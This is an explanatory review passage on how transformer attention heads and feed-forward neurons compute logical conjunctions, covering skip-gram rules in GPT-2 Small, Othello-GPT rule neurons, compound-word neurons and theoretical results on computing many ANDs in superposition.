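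An earlier feed-forward layer can get around this limit by merging the two variables at each position into one variable with a separate value for every combination. A single selector can then implement any Boolean operation on them. The merged variable needs more space, since two variables with 100 values each become one with 10,000. Lindner and colleagues also left this merging out of the compiler, but could still rewrite all the tasks from the paper that introduced the programming language. The theorem concerns perfect selection, so a trained head may still work if it gives more weight to tokens that meet both conditions.

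### Rules in the heads of GPT-2 Small

Friedman and colleagues used the sum over pairs to extract rules automatically from GPT-2 Small. They took features from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set. One autoencoder supplied 24,576 features for the input of a layer, and they trained another with 2,048 features on the output of each head. An output feature's strength is

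ReLU(Σᵢ aₜᵢ Σₖ fₖ(i) vₖ),

where aₜᵢ is the attention weight on position i and vₖ, the value score, is the amount by which input feature k raises the output feature if the head attends to it. The attention weights in turn depend on the pair weights wⱼₖ, which they call attention scores.

With 24,576 features on each of the query and key sides, about 604 million pairs are possible. For each output feature, the researchers kept the 100 key features with the highest value scores. For each of those, they kept the 100 query features with the highest attention scores, which left 10,000 pairs. They ranked these pairs once by attention score times value score, and once by how sensitive the output feature was to each pair, measured on a small set of texts.

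A key-query pair with positive scores gives a skip-gram rule, written [key] … [query] → output. One feature in the first layer is active mostly at "then" when "If" comes earlier, and this pair alone explains most of its behavior. Another feature has a longer list of pairs, in which "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck" pair with later words such as "cruise", "sober" and "seat". The list works as an OR of ANDs, since the two words of any one pair are enough to predict that the feature will be active.

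To test the lists, Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from every head. They tested each feature on 50 of the texts that activated it most and 50 random texts that did not activate it. They measured precision, the share of predicted activations that were real, and recall, the share of real activations that the rules predicted. Across all layers combined, both rankings predicted activations fairly well. Ranking by sensitivity reached higher recall with fewer pairs but had lower precision. In later layers, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was lower, and features needed more pairs. They suggest that the input features may suit those layers less well.

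The test can easily miss rules that are too broad. A random text rarely contains both "If" and "then", so there would seldom be a counterexample to a rule that wrongly predicts activity whenever the two occur together. Counting a feature as on or off also discards information about how active it is.

### Absence and counting

An absence rule works through competition for attention. One first-layer feature follows the rule [://] … [com] and is active at the end of web addresses, but it is much less active if the text contains "twitter". For the query "com", "twitter" has an attention score of 0.097 and "://" has 0.079, so "twitter" reduces the attention that "://" receives. The value score is −0.007 for "twitter" and 0.119 for "://". If the input features had a strength of 1, the sum inside the ReLU would be 0.119 with all the attention on "://" and 0.056 with the attention split equally between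 the two tokens. Nearly all of the drop comes from the lost attention, because the value score of "twitter" is only slightly negative. A researcher who reads only the texts that activate this feature would see ordinary web addresses and could easily miss the exception.

Friedman and colleagues give three figures for how common such distractors are. Across the whole model, a majority of the features with a skip-gram rule have them. The other two figures are for the first layer, where absence rules are rarer than in later layers. One is "over a third" of the features with a skip-gram rule, and the other is described only as "over a fourth" of features. Both could be correct if about a quarter of first-layer features have no skip-gram rule, but the paper doesn't reconcile them.

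The overall figure comes from a check that uses only the model's weights. For each feature, the check takes the best key and query pair and looks for another key with a higher attention score for the same query and a negative value score. This measures how many features a distractor could suppress, but not how often suppression happens. In real text, between 5% and 25% of the examples that fit a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor, and average activation was lower on those examples. When the researchers added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of a text, the first-layer features became less active with each copy.

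Repetition can also strengthen a feature. One feature in the first layer tends to be more active when "games" occurs several times. Softmax makes it possible to count matching tokens. If each one has the same score as a default token and all other tokens have very low scores, then w matches leave the default token with a weight of 1/(1 + w), which is 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 for one, two and three matches. Tracr counts this way, using a feed-forward layer to recover w from the weight. When some tokens promote an output and others suppress it, the result can depend on which are more numerous. An attention head can check parentheses this way, by comparing the numbers of opening and closing ones.

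Competition also lets a single layer of attention compute functions that no sum of separate skip-gram rules can. Suppose a text is "very good", "very bad", "not good" or "not bad", followed by a colon, and the model must predict "praise" or "blame". No single word helps, because each occurs equally often with both answers. Two heads can solve this. The first head attends to "not" if it is present, and adds nothing. Otherwise it attends to the adjective, adding 2 to "praise" for "good" or 2 to "blame" for "bad". The second head always attends to the adjective, adding 1 to "blame" for "good" or 1 to "praise" for "bad".

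| Text | First head | Second head | "Praise" minus "blame" |
|---|---|---|---|
| very good | praise +2 | blame +1 | +1 |
| very bad | blame +2 | praise +1 | −1 |
| not good | 0 | blame +1 | −1 |
| not bad | 0 | praise +1 | +1 |

The adjective's effect reverses when "not" is present, even though the heads' outputs are only added together and there are no neurons. The nonlinear step is the first head's shift of attention from the adjective to "not". A list of the separate pairs and their scores doesn't show this shift unless one also works out which pairs would compete in the same text. Kamath and colleagues' method has a similar limit, since it gives the scores at every position but doesn't automatically pick out the ones that divert attention.

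### Where a head attends and what it copies

The pair of features that determines where a head attends does not always determine what the head adds to the residual stream. Friedman and colleagues simplified their search by assuming that the key feature that attracts attention also drives the output. This assumption fails for a feature that is active when the previous word is an adjective, because the head attends to that word for its position but its output depends on the word's meaning.

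This separation explains the "keep … in bay" error. Elhage and colleagues describe a head's effect on three tokens as f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) f₂(a, c), where a is the earlier token, b is the current one and c is a possible next one. The first factor is the attention and the second is what the head copies. Suppose the head gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.5 when the current token is "in" and 0.4 when it is "at", and that full attention to "keep" would add 4 to the logit of "mind" and 5 to that of "bay".

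| Current word | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| at | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The two correct phrases each get a boost of 2.0, and the two wrong ones get 2.5 and 1.6. The product of the correct boosts always equals the product of the wrong ones, because both products contain the same four factors. So the head can't make both wrong boosts small while keeping both correct ones large.

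Other parts of the model can compensate. If the direct path from the current word to the output adds 1 to "mind" after "in" and 1 to "bay" after "at", the right word scores highest in both rows, though the wrong one is still boosted. A second head would remove the errors, because one head could attend to "keep" only from "in" and promote "mind", while the other attends to it only from "at" and promotes "bay". Elhage and colleagues presumed that other effects would partly mask such errors in larger models, but did not test this.

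Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to use the two-head solution to check facts. When Kamath and colleagues asked it whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attended from "yellow" to "banana" and activated a feature for plausible properties. When they changed "yellow" to "red", a different set attended to "banana" and activated a feature for statements that don't fit. Together, the banana and yellow features raised the scores in the first set and lowered them in the second, while the banana and red features did the reverse. What each set copies is fixed, and whether the color fits the object determines which set is active. Kamath and colleagues tested this by replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the queries of these heads, which changed Claude's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads behaved similarly on "18+5=23?", so they may check for agreement in general.

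### Attention or feed-forward layers

A transformer could compute conjunctions in either its attention or its neurons. In many accounts, attention gathers information and the feed-forward layer then does the logic. Shin and Matzinger (2025), in *Is logical analysis performed by transformers taking place in self-attention*, compared this design with one that moves the logic into attention. They gave a one-layer transformer sequences of 50 random symbols from a set of ten. At each position, it had to output a number that depended on the current symbol and the one before it. They drew these numbers at random for all 100 possible pairs, so the model could not get them right by adding up a separate effect for each symbol.

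The first solutions were built by hand. In the design that gathers first, the attention scores depend only on position, and the head fetches the previous symbol. Later weights then identify the pair. The simplest version needs a neuron for each of the 100 pairs, but a second version does not. In the attention design, the scores depend only on the symbols. The matrix M holds the table of 100 numbers, so the head looks up the answer for every pair of positions at once. A ReLU then keeps only the answer for neighboring positions. This last step is a conjunction of the kind a neuron computes, so attention computes only part of the logic in this design too.

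Shin and Matzinger then trained a model that could learn any of these solutions and added a penalty to push it toward one of them. Both versions of the gathering design reached a much lower error than the attention design. The model did best without a penalty, mixing the attention design with the second version of the gathering design.

The result favors gathering first, but the task suits that approach because the relevant symbol is always one step back and can be found by position alone. In the banana example, the head has to compare what the two tokens mean. The experiment also left out the softmax, which creates the competition that absence and counting rules depend on. It does show that training can split a conjunction between attention and the feed-forward layer, so a researcher who examines only one of them may find only part of the mechanism.

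## Neurons that fire only when several conditions hold

Once attention has brought several features to one position, a feed-forward neuron there can test whether they are all present. In older models, the neuron adds up its inputs and applies a threshold. In most current language models, it multiplies two sums.

### Thresholds

The neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) computes AND because its bias, the constant −1, cancels either input alone. For k features that are each 0 or 1, the same design is

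ReLU(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ − (k − 1)).

If all k features are present, the sum is k and the output is 1. If any is missing, the sum is at most k − 1 and the output is 0. A feature that must be absent gets a weight of −1 and doesn't count toward k. For example, ReLU(a + b − c − 1) is 1 only when a and b are present and c is not.

This idea dates from the 1940s, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the model neurons reviewed in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026). Such a neuron computes AND or OR depending on its threshold, and an inhibitory input provides NOT. A network of these neurons can compute any yes-or-no function as an OR of ANDs, with one AND for each combination of inputs that should give "yes", but the number of ANDs can be enormous. Svete and Cotterell (2024) prove in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* that a transformer can exactly reproduce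 any model that predicts a token from the n − 1 tokens before it. In one of their constructions, each of n − 1 heads fetches one earlier token, and a feed-forward layer has a separate AND for every possible sequence of n − 1 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and two earlier tokens, this construction needs 2.5 billion ANDs.

Longer conjunctions are harder to detect when the inputs are noisy. Without noise, the sum with all k features present is 1 higher than the sum with one missing, whatever the value of k. But errors in the inputs add up. If each input can be off by δ in either direction, the gap can shrink to 1 − 2kδ, which reaches zero at δ = 0.25 for two features and at δ = 0.05 for ten.

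Independent random errors partly cancel. Suppose each input's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the cutoff is k − ½, halfway between the sum when all k conditions hold and the sum when one fails. When all the conditions hold, the neuron fails to fire in about one case in 5,000 with two conditions, 6% of cases with ten and 16% with 25.

### Gates

A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, g and u. A neuron of the common SwiGLU type outputs Swish(g) × u, where Swish(g) = g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) is a smooth function similar to ReLU (*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, 2025). According to *Prox* (2026), gated layers have largely replaced ungated ones, and Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral all use SwiGLU.

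If g reads feature a and u reads feature b, and both are 0 or 1, the output is 0.73 when both are present and 0 otherwise. This is AND up to a constant factor, and it needs no bias. The two designs behave differently on other inputs:

| a | b | ReLU(a + b − 1) | Swish(a) × b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.52 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.73 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.27 |

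In the third row, as in attention scores, one strong feature can't make the product nonzero by itself. A product also tolerates slightly more noise than a sum. If each input can be off by δ, a plain product ab separates "both" from "only one" by at least 1 − 3δ, compared with 1 − 4δ for the sum.

In the fifth row, the gated neuron's output is negative, so it subtracts its output vector from the stream instead of adding it. One gated neuron can therefore respond to two conjunctions, "g and u" and "g and the opposite of u", with opposite effects. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, count each gated neuron as two features for this reason. They also show that a strongly active neuron nearly multiplies its two readings, and they summarize its positive side by a single direction, the sum of its two input weight vectors. This summary hides the conjunction,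 because

gu = ¼(g + u)² − ¼(g − u)².

A large product requires a large sum, but the two readings also have to be similar. For example, readings of 2 and 2 have a product of 4, while readings of 4 and 0 have the same sum but a product of 0.

A gated neuron can test three conditions if its gate includes a threshold. For example, Swish(10(a + b − 1)) × c is about 10 when all three features are present and within 0.0005 of zero otherwise. The −1 can come from a constant part of the residual stream.

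### A neuron in Othello-GPT

The most closely studied rule neurons are in Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters. Researchers trained it on 20 million games of random legal play to predict the next move in the board game Othello from the list of earlier moves. They did not give it the board or the rules.

In Othello, a player puts a disc on an empty square of an 8 × 8 board. The move is legal only if, in at least one direction, the square is followed by an unbroken line of one or more of the opponent's discs and then by one of the player's own. The opponent's discs in that line then change color. Legality is therefore an OR of ANDs, because all the conditions must hold together in at least one direction.

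*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work on how the model represents the board. From the end of layer 4 onward (counting from 0), linear classifiers can identify each square as empty, "mine" or "theirs" with over 99% accuracy. "Mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move. Changing the residual stream along these classifiers' directions also changes which moves the model predicts. The opponent made the last move, so the discs it flipped are now "theirs", and the model has to update how it represents them.

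*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* is a case study of one such update. It starts from a position in which the model had no clear representation of the square C4's state after layer 0 but represented it as "theirs" after layer 1. The same kind of sum as in direct logit attribution, applied to the "C4 is mine" direction instead of a token's logit, gave −0.77 for layer 1's feed-forward neurons and +0.19 for its attention. Neuron 421 in that layer (L1N421) supplied about 37% of the change. Its output vector pushes B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs" together. These squares lie in a line below A4, which is on the edge of the board.

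About 60% of this neuron's activation came from the signal that A4 was the last move, partly through another neuron in layer 0. This path therefore explains 20–25% of the change in how the model represents C4. Two other neurons that also mark squares below A4 as "theirs" supplied another 30%.

A rule that always marked these squares after A4 would often be wrong, because a disc on A4 may flip discs along the edge or a diagonal instead. In 13 of the 50 games the author examined, B4 and C4 did not both become "theirs" after A4. In six of these games, one of the two squares was empty and L1N421 did not fire. In the other seven, both squares held discs but at least one was "mine", and the neuron fired anyway. The author concluded that the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 both hold discs.

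This is a conjunction of three conditions, but it only approximates the rules of Othello. In the seven games where the neuron misfired, the model reached the right answer between layers 1 and 4. The evidence for the condition on C4 is weak. B4 was the empty square in five of the six games where the neuron stayed silent, and C4 in only one. The author did not look for the mechanism that checks C4.

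The author did look for the mechanism that checks B4, by comparing the inputs to L1N421 in a game where B4 held a disc with those in a game where it was empty:

| Source of input to L1N421 | B4 holds a disc | B4 is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Layer 0 attention | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| Layer 0 neurons | 1.12 | −0.58 |
| Layer 1 attention | −0.08 | −0.31 |
| Total | 3.54 | 0.48 |

The layer 0 neurons changed from supporting L1N421 to opposing it, mainly because of a neuron called L0N377. That neuron fires at A4 unless B4 appears earlier in the list of moves. If B4 does appear, three attention heads carry a strong negative signal from it and keep L0N377 off. Let a be 1 if A4 was the last move, and let b be 1 if B4 holds a disc. L0N377 then computes "a and not b", and subtracting it from the A4 signal gives

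a − a(1 − b) = ab.

The model thus computes an AND by vetoing the exception. The veto may not be the whole explanation, because the input from layer 0's attention also fell by 1.30, compared with 1.70 for the input from the neurons, and the author did not interpret that drop. The case study traces weights and activations but doesn't report what happens when L1N421 is removed.

### Many local rules

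The case study is part of a larger 2024 project that looked for similar rules across the whole board. Othello has 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, each consisting of an empty square, a line of the opponent's discs and one of the player's own. The researchers counted a neuron as on when its activation exceeded a cutoff. They found 610 neurons in the second half of the network that each detected a set of patterns almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99 across 60,000 board positions. All the patterns in a neuron's set made the same move legal, so each neuron computes an OR of ANDs. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75% of the patterns.

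Removing one of these neurons from layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and changed the probabilities of other moves by only 0.03%. In the last layer, removing one raised the probability of its move by 15% on average. The last-layer neurons suppress legal moves, perhaps because the model has to give every legal move the same probability in random games.

The researchers concluded that Othello-GPT relies on many independent rules, each tied to particular squares. They saw its estimate of a square's state change back and forth between layers, as it would if imperfect rules outweighed each other. However, they could not rule out that the model also uses a single compact algorithm.

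Readers of the project objected that a compact algorithm can look the same. A short program that loops over the board also runs many small local checks, and a transformer has to run many of them in parallel. It also can't just update the board it computed at the previous move, because that board exists only in later layers, which the earlier layers at the next move can't access.

### Fitting trees to neurons

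Singh and colleagues automated the search with decision trees, which predict a number from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. For each neuron, they trained a tree to predict its activation from the true state of the board, the last move and the squares that had just flipped. Each path through a tree had at most four questions. A path that leads to a high activation is an AND of its answers, and the whole tree is an OR of those paths.

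In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons (45%). They described neurons better than a weighted sum of the same board features did, as expected if the neurons respond to conjunctions.

The limit of four questions may have excluded some rule neurons. A pattern that flips three or more discs involves at least five squares, so no single path can check them all. This applies to 440 of the 1,036 patterns, based on a count of the possible lines on the board, though long lines are less common in play.

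The researchers then replaced the neurons that the trees described well with the trees' predictions, in several layers at once. The model still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed these neurons or fixed them at their average activation, accuracy fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues tested specific rules. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns of three squares that would make it legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They removed the neurons whose trees responded to one pattern, the target. Then they compared positions where only the target was present with positions where only the other pattern, the control, was present.

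| Effect on the square's prediction | Target, all 60 squares | Control, all 60 squares | Target, outer 48 | Control, outer 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit | 1.61 | 0.72 | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of original probability | 29% | 9% | 34% | 8% |
| Fell below 1% of original probability | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

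The neurons are therefore partly specific to their patterns. A neuron that only detected "this square is legal" would have affected both columns equally. According to the paper's abstract, the effect is 5 to 10 times stronger for the target pattern, but this ratio depends on the measure. The average fall in probability is only about twice as large. Most squares also kept more than a tenth of their original probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model has other ways of predicting these moves that their trees do not capture.

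### Evidence against rule neurons

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a bachelor's thesis project whose author expected to confirm that neurons compute flips by simple rules. Each rule specified a disc at the end of a line, a direction and the number of discs to flip. The author had found neurons whose weights seemed to fit such rules. In two example positions, a single neuron seemed to explain why the model marked a square as flipped, and an intervention confirmed this in one of them.

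The author matched neurons to rules by comparing each neuron's average activation across 10,000 games when a rule applied and when it didn't. For each move, the program then left unchanged only the neurons matched to rules that applied, and fixed all the others at their average activation. If the account had been right, the model should still have marked the correct squares as flipped. It did no better than when the program fixed every neuron at its average, except in the later layers, where so many neurons matched a rule that the program left much of the layer intact.

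The author considered this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons follow interpretable rules. The test covered only one family of rules, used a loose criterion for matching, and may have had a bug. It was also more demanding than the experiments on legal moves, because it required the matched neurons to do a layer's work alone, while Singh and colleagues left the rest of the network running when they removed or replaced neurons. Holding the other neurons fixed would also disable any that correct mistakes, and L1N421's misfires show that the model needs such corrections.

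The results are compatible if rule neurons account for much of the prediction of legal moves in layers 5 and 6, while earlier layers track the board in a more distributed way. The same thesis project found that attention heads in the earlier layers roughly copy each disc's color from previous moves, giving more weight to moves that flipped it. Singh and colleagues did not try to describe such mechanisms.

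In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear classifiers can separate legal from illegal moves using the residual stream after layer 5. The model has therefore combined the conditions for legality in some form by that layer, although they did not test whether the model uses the directions they found. They also found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% near the end. Imperfect local rules could produce such errors, but they did not trace the errors to particular neurons.

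### Compound words in language models

Language has no complete list of rules to compare neurons with, so researchers began with simple conjunctions such as pairs of words. "Social security" means something that neither word means alone. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched the Pythia models, whose neurons are ungated, for neurons that detect 21 such compounds. They trained linear classifiers that could read only a few neurons, and included examples in which each word appeared with a different partner.

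For each compound, they found many individual neurons that separated it almost perfectly from these near misses. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model was active for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". A researcher who looked only at the 20 texts that activated it most strongly would have missed most of this variety.

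Adding the activations of several neurons removed much of the ambiguity. Three neurons in one layer all responded to "social security" and mostly ignored phrases with only one of the two words. Each also responded to other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but these phrases differed between neurons. The sum of the three activations was therefore higher for "social security" than for nearly every other phrase the researchers observed. This works well for phrases because only one phrase can end at any given token, so two phrases that activate the same neuron never occur at once.

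Consistent with this account, neurons in the first quarter of the layers tended to have both large input weights and strongly negative biases, as a threshold AND requires. But Gurnee and colleagues did not remove the compound-word neurons to test whether the models depend on them.

They also warn that a classifier that reads several neurons can detect a conjunction that the model never computes. Suppose one neuron responds to living people, another to women and a third to soccer players. A classifier that adds their activations and applies a cutoff of 2.5 will detect living female soccer players, even if no part of the model does. The social security neurons are better evidence that the model itself computes a conjunction, because each responds mainly to the two words together.

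Newer models show a similar pattern. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-token phrases. Classifiers that read neurons detected the phrases with an average score of 0.988, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the text that most activated the chosen neuron matched the target phrase in close to 0% of cases. The figure was 20.1% in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons and uses only some of them for each token. So a single neuron can carry information about a particular pair of tokens, but it is rarely dedicated to that pair. Models can also compute more conjunctions than they have neurons by sharing neurons among many conjunctions.

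### Groups of neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the units of transcoders, which are wide networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer with only a few units active at a time. Transcoder units matched the target phrase in 75.6% of cases. But when the researchers trained a second transcoder from a different random start, most of the units that reappeared were close copies of single neurons. They are therefore unsure how far the original model itself represents the phrase features.

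One of their examples suggests that some features do consist of several neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it activated three neurons in layer 22 that each had several unrelated meanings, but no neuron dedicated to red. Some transcoder units combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. The researchers consider this evidence preliminary.

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) describes a more direct search for such groups. The method rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of non-negative amounts of patterns, each involving a group of neurons. It can identify neurons that are active together, but it can't determine whether a later component depends on all of them.

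Naming what a combination represents is also difficult. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) studies units of sparse autoencoders instead of feed-forward neurons, and finds that the tokens activating two units at once can express a concept that neither unit expresses alone. To check this, the researchers wrote a rule describing each overlap and looked for the unit that best fit the tokens the rule accepted. In 24 of 37 cases, the best fit was a third, much larger unit. Of those that a language model judged, about half had a meaning unrelated to the overlap. For example, the best fit for one overlap that seemed to consist of farming terms was a unit for everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese.

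*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced whole tasks through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. After a phrase such as "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form, with every other neuron fixed at its average. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features need about as many units.

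They also studied the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, using a version of the model trained for chat. They picked out 23 neurons with clear meanings from 257 important ones and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital for most of 50 similar questions.

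These results show that a few neurons, or even one, can control one of the two requirements, but not that any neuron computes the conjunction of "Texas" and "capital". The mistakes resemble those of the additive model in the Colosseum example, where losing one set of scores leaves answers that meet only the other requirement. The "say Austin" neurons could still be conjunction detectors. If so, they should become inactive when either the "Texas" group or the "say a capital" group is off, but Arora and colleagues did not test this.

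## Computing many conjunctions with few neurons

As the number of features grows, there are soon too many conjunctions to give each its own neuron. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of m features, or about 500 billion for a million features. A model needs fewer neurons if conjunctions share them, as they seem to in the Pythia models for "social security" and other phrases. Theorists have worked out how far this sharing can go, and researchers have trained small networks to see whether they learn it.

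### The universal AND task

Hänni and colleagues study a task they call universal AND. The inputs are m features, each 0 or 1, and a single layer of d ReLU neurons has to let later layers recover the AND of every pair of features through a linear readout, which is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations plus a constant. The readouts don't use up any neurons, since later layers already begin by taking weighted sums.

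The savings depend on few features being active at once. A text may contain a mention of the Colosseum and a request for a country, but almost none of the other features a model can recognize. An input is s-sparse if at most s features are active. With three active features out of 1,000, only three of the 499,500 pairwise conjunctions are true, so conjunctions that share a neuron are rarely true at the same time.

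### Random subsets of the inputs

In the construction by Hänni and colleagues, each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1. Its output is the number of active inputs in its subset minus one, or zero if none are active. The neuron therefore fires when at least two of its inputs are active, but its output doesn't show which ones. The readout for features a and b is the average output of the neurons that read both.

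Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, each neuron reads each input with probability 0.1, and three inputs are active. About 100 neurons read both inputs a and b, and about ten of these also read any given third input.

| Active inputs | Output of the neurons that read both a and b | Average readout |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and one other | 1, or 2 if they also read the other input | 1.10 |
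| a and two others | 1 for each of the two others they read | 0.20 |
| Three others | 0, unless they read at least two of the three | 0.03 |

The other active inputs can only raise the readout, but a cutoff of 0.65 still separates the first row from the rest. By a standard tail bound, there is at most about a 1% chance that a random wiring of this size puts the readout on the wrong side of the cutoff for even one combination of a pair and three active inputs. Using a separate neuron for each pair would take 50 times as many neurons.

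Nothing in the table depends on the total number of inputs, m. Adding inputs only creates more combinations for which the random wiring could fail by chance, so the number of neurons can grow very slowly with m.

For the general proof, Hänni and colleagues connect each input to each neuron with probability p = (log m)²/√d. On average, p²d = (log m)⁴ neurons then read both a and b. There are two cases for the error, which these estimates give up to constant factors:

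- If neither a nor b is active, a neuron that reads both fires only if it also reads two other active inputs. There are at most s² pairs of such inputs, and on average (log m)⁸/d neurons read a, b and a given pair. Each outputs at most s. Dividing the total by (log m)⁴ gives an error of s³(log m)⁴/d.
- If a, b or both are active, one other active input is enough to cause an error. On average, (log m)⁶/√d neurons read a, b and a given third input, which leads to an error of s²(log m)²/√d.

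The second error is larger in a big network, but both shrink as d grows.

### Why a cutoff is not enough

Hänni and colleagues use the stricter of the two standards described earlier, which requires each feature's readout to be within ε of its true value on every allowed input. They call this linear representation with error ε. Later layers can compute with features represented this way. For example, if the readouts for a and b are each within ε, a ReLU neuron that adds them and subtracts 1 outputs a value within 2ε of a AND b.

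Features can be hard to combine when a cutoff separates the inputs where they are on from those where they are off, but with no gap between the two groups. Suppose the input is a point (x, y) in a square centered on zero, one feature is on when x is positive, and the other is on when y is positive. A cutoff at zero separates each feature perfectly. But points on opposite sides of the cutoff can be almost identical, and a layer with finite weights can't turn an arbitrarily small difference into a jump from 0 to 1. So no further layer can represent the conjunction accurately.

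The paper uses this example to prove its stronger theorem, that even a cutoff can fail to separate the conjunction after another layer. The example doesn't show that, because three ReLU neurons can compute the smaller of x and y as

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − y),

which is positive exactly when both features are on. The theorem does hold if one of the two features also counts as on at exactly zero, but that is a borderline case. The practical difficulty is that the gap between "on" and "off" can be too small to use.

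### How many neurons the layer needs

For a fixed s, Hänni and colleagues prove that Õ(1/ε²) neurons are enough to represent every pairwise AND with error ε, where Õ omits constants and powers of log m. Their proof sketch uses (log m)⁸/ε² neurons, up to a constant.

The dependence on ε can't get much better. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a lower limit on the errors when linear readouts recover F features from fewer than F dimensions. If each readout gives 1 for its own feature, the root-mean-square value of its responses to the other features is at least

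√((F − d)/(d(F − 1))),

averaged over all the readouts. This is close to 1/√d when F is much larger than d, so an error below ε takes roughly 1/ε² neurons.

The powers of log m, however, can be enormous. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features. With ε = 0.1 and no other constant, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as if each pair had its own neuron. The theorem describes how the number of neurons grows with m, but it is a poor guide to how many a network of realistic size needs.

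The layer needs more neurons if the input features are already in superposition. The paper gives two different figures for this case, Õ(m^(2/3)) in the abstract and Õ(√m/ε²) in the theorem. For m = 1,000,000 features, ignoring the factors hidden by Õ and treating ε as a constant, these come to about 10,000 and 1,000 neurons.

A rough estimate explains the exponent 2/3. Reading one superposed feature picks up interference of about 1/√d. A neuron reads about pm features, so if their interference is random, it adds up to about √(pm/d). Since p is close to 1/√d, this sum stays small only when m is below about d^1.5, or equivalently when d is above about m^(2/3). The same exponent appears in the paper's result for deep networks. According to the proof sketch for the single layer, tracking the errors carefully lowers the exponent to 1/2, but the sketch doesn't include the derivation. The two results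 are compatible because both are upper bounds on the width needed.

### Random weights are enough

Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with random, normally distributed weights and no biases also represents every pairwise AND, again with Õ(1/ε²) neurons, so the wiring doesn't have to be designed. Only the readout has to depend on the pair of features. For features a and b, it adds the activations of neurons whose weights on a and b have the same sign, subtracts those of neurons whose weights have opposite signs, and rescales the result.

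In the simplest version, each weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The table gives the output of each type of neuron when no other input is active. The label (+, −) means a weight of +1 on a and −1 on b.

| a | b | (+, +) | (−, −) | (+, −) | (−, +) | Half of same minus opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
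| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Other active inputs add noise to each neuron, but they can't bias the readout in the first three rows. If b is off, its weight has no effect on the neuron's output. Neurons whose two weights agree therefore have the same average output as neurons whose weights differ, and the two groups cancel in the readout.

The last row is less stable. One other active input lowers its average readout from 1 to 0.5, so the right scale depends on how many features are active. For superposed inputs, Hänni and colleagues correct for this by adding two layers that bring all inputs to about the same length. They also find that the number of features in this setting can be any fixed power of d, so even a width of √m may be more than necessary.

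These conjunctions are readable in a network that has learned nothing, so finding a readout for one doesn't show that the model uses it.

### Several layers in a row

ANDs are enough to build other functions. For example, "exactly one of a and b" equals a + b − 2ab, where ab is the AND, so a readout can compute it from the two features and their AND. For conjunctions of n features, Hänni and colleagues lower the bias to −(n − 1) and connect each neuron to more inputs. A single layer can therefore compute any small logical circuit, but the width it needs grows exponentially with the number of steps in the circuit.

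A deep network can compute one step per layer instead, but then the errors accumulate. If each layer doubles the error, an initial error of 0.01 can reach 0.64 after six layers. The solution in the paper is to follow each AND layer with a layer that rounds. The function

3 × (ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3))

turns every value below 1/3 into 0 and every value above 2/3 into 1, which removes small errors completely. The correction layer spreads each feature over a random set of neurons with random signs, then applies a longer version of this function that rounds each neuron's value to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2.

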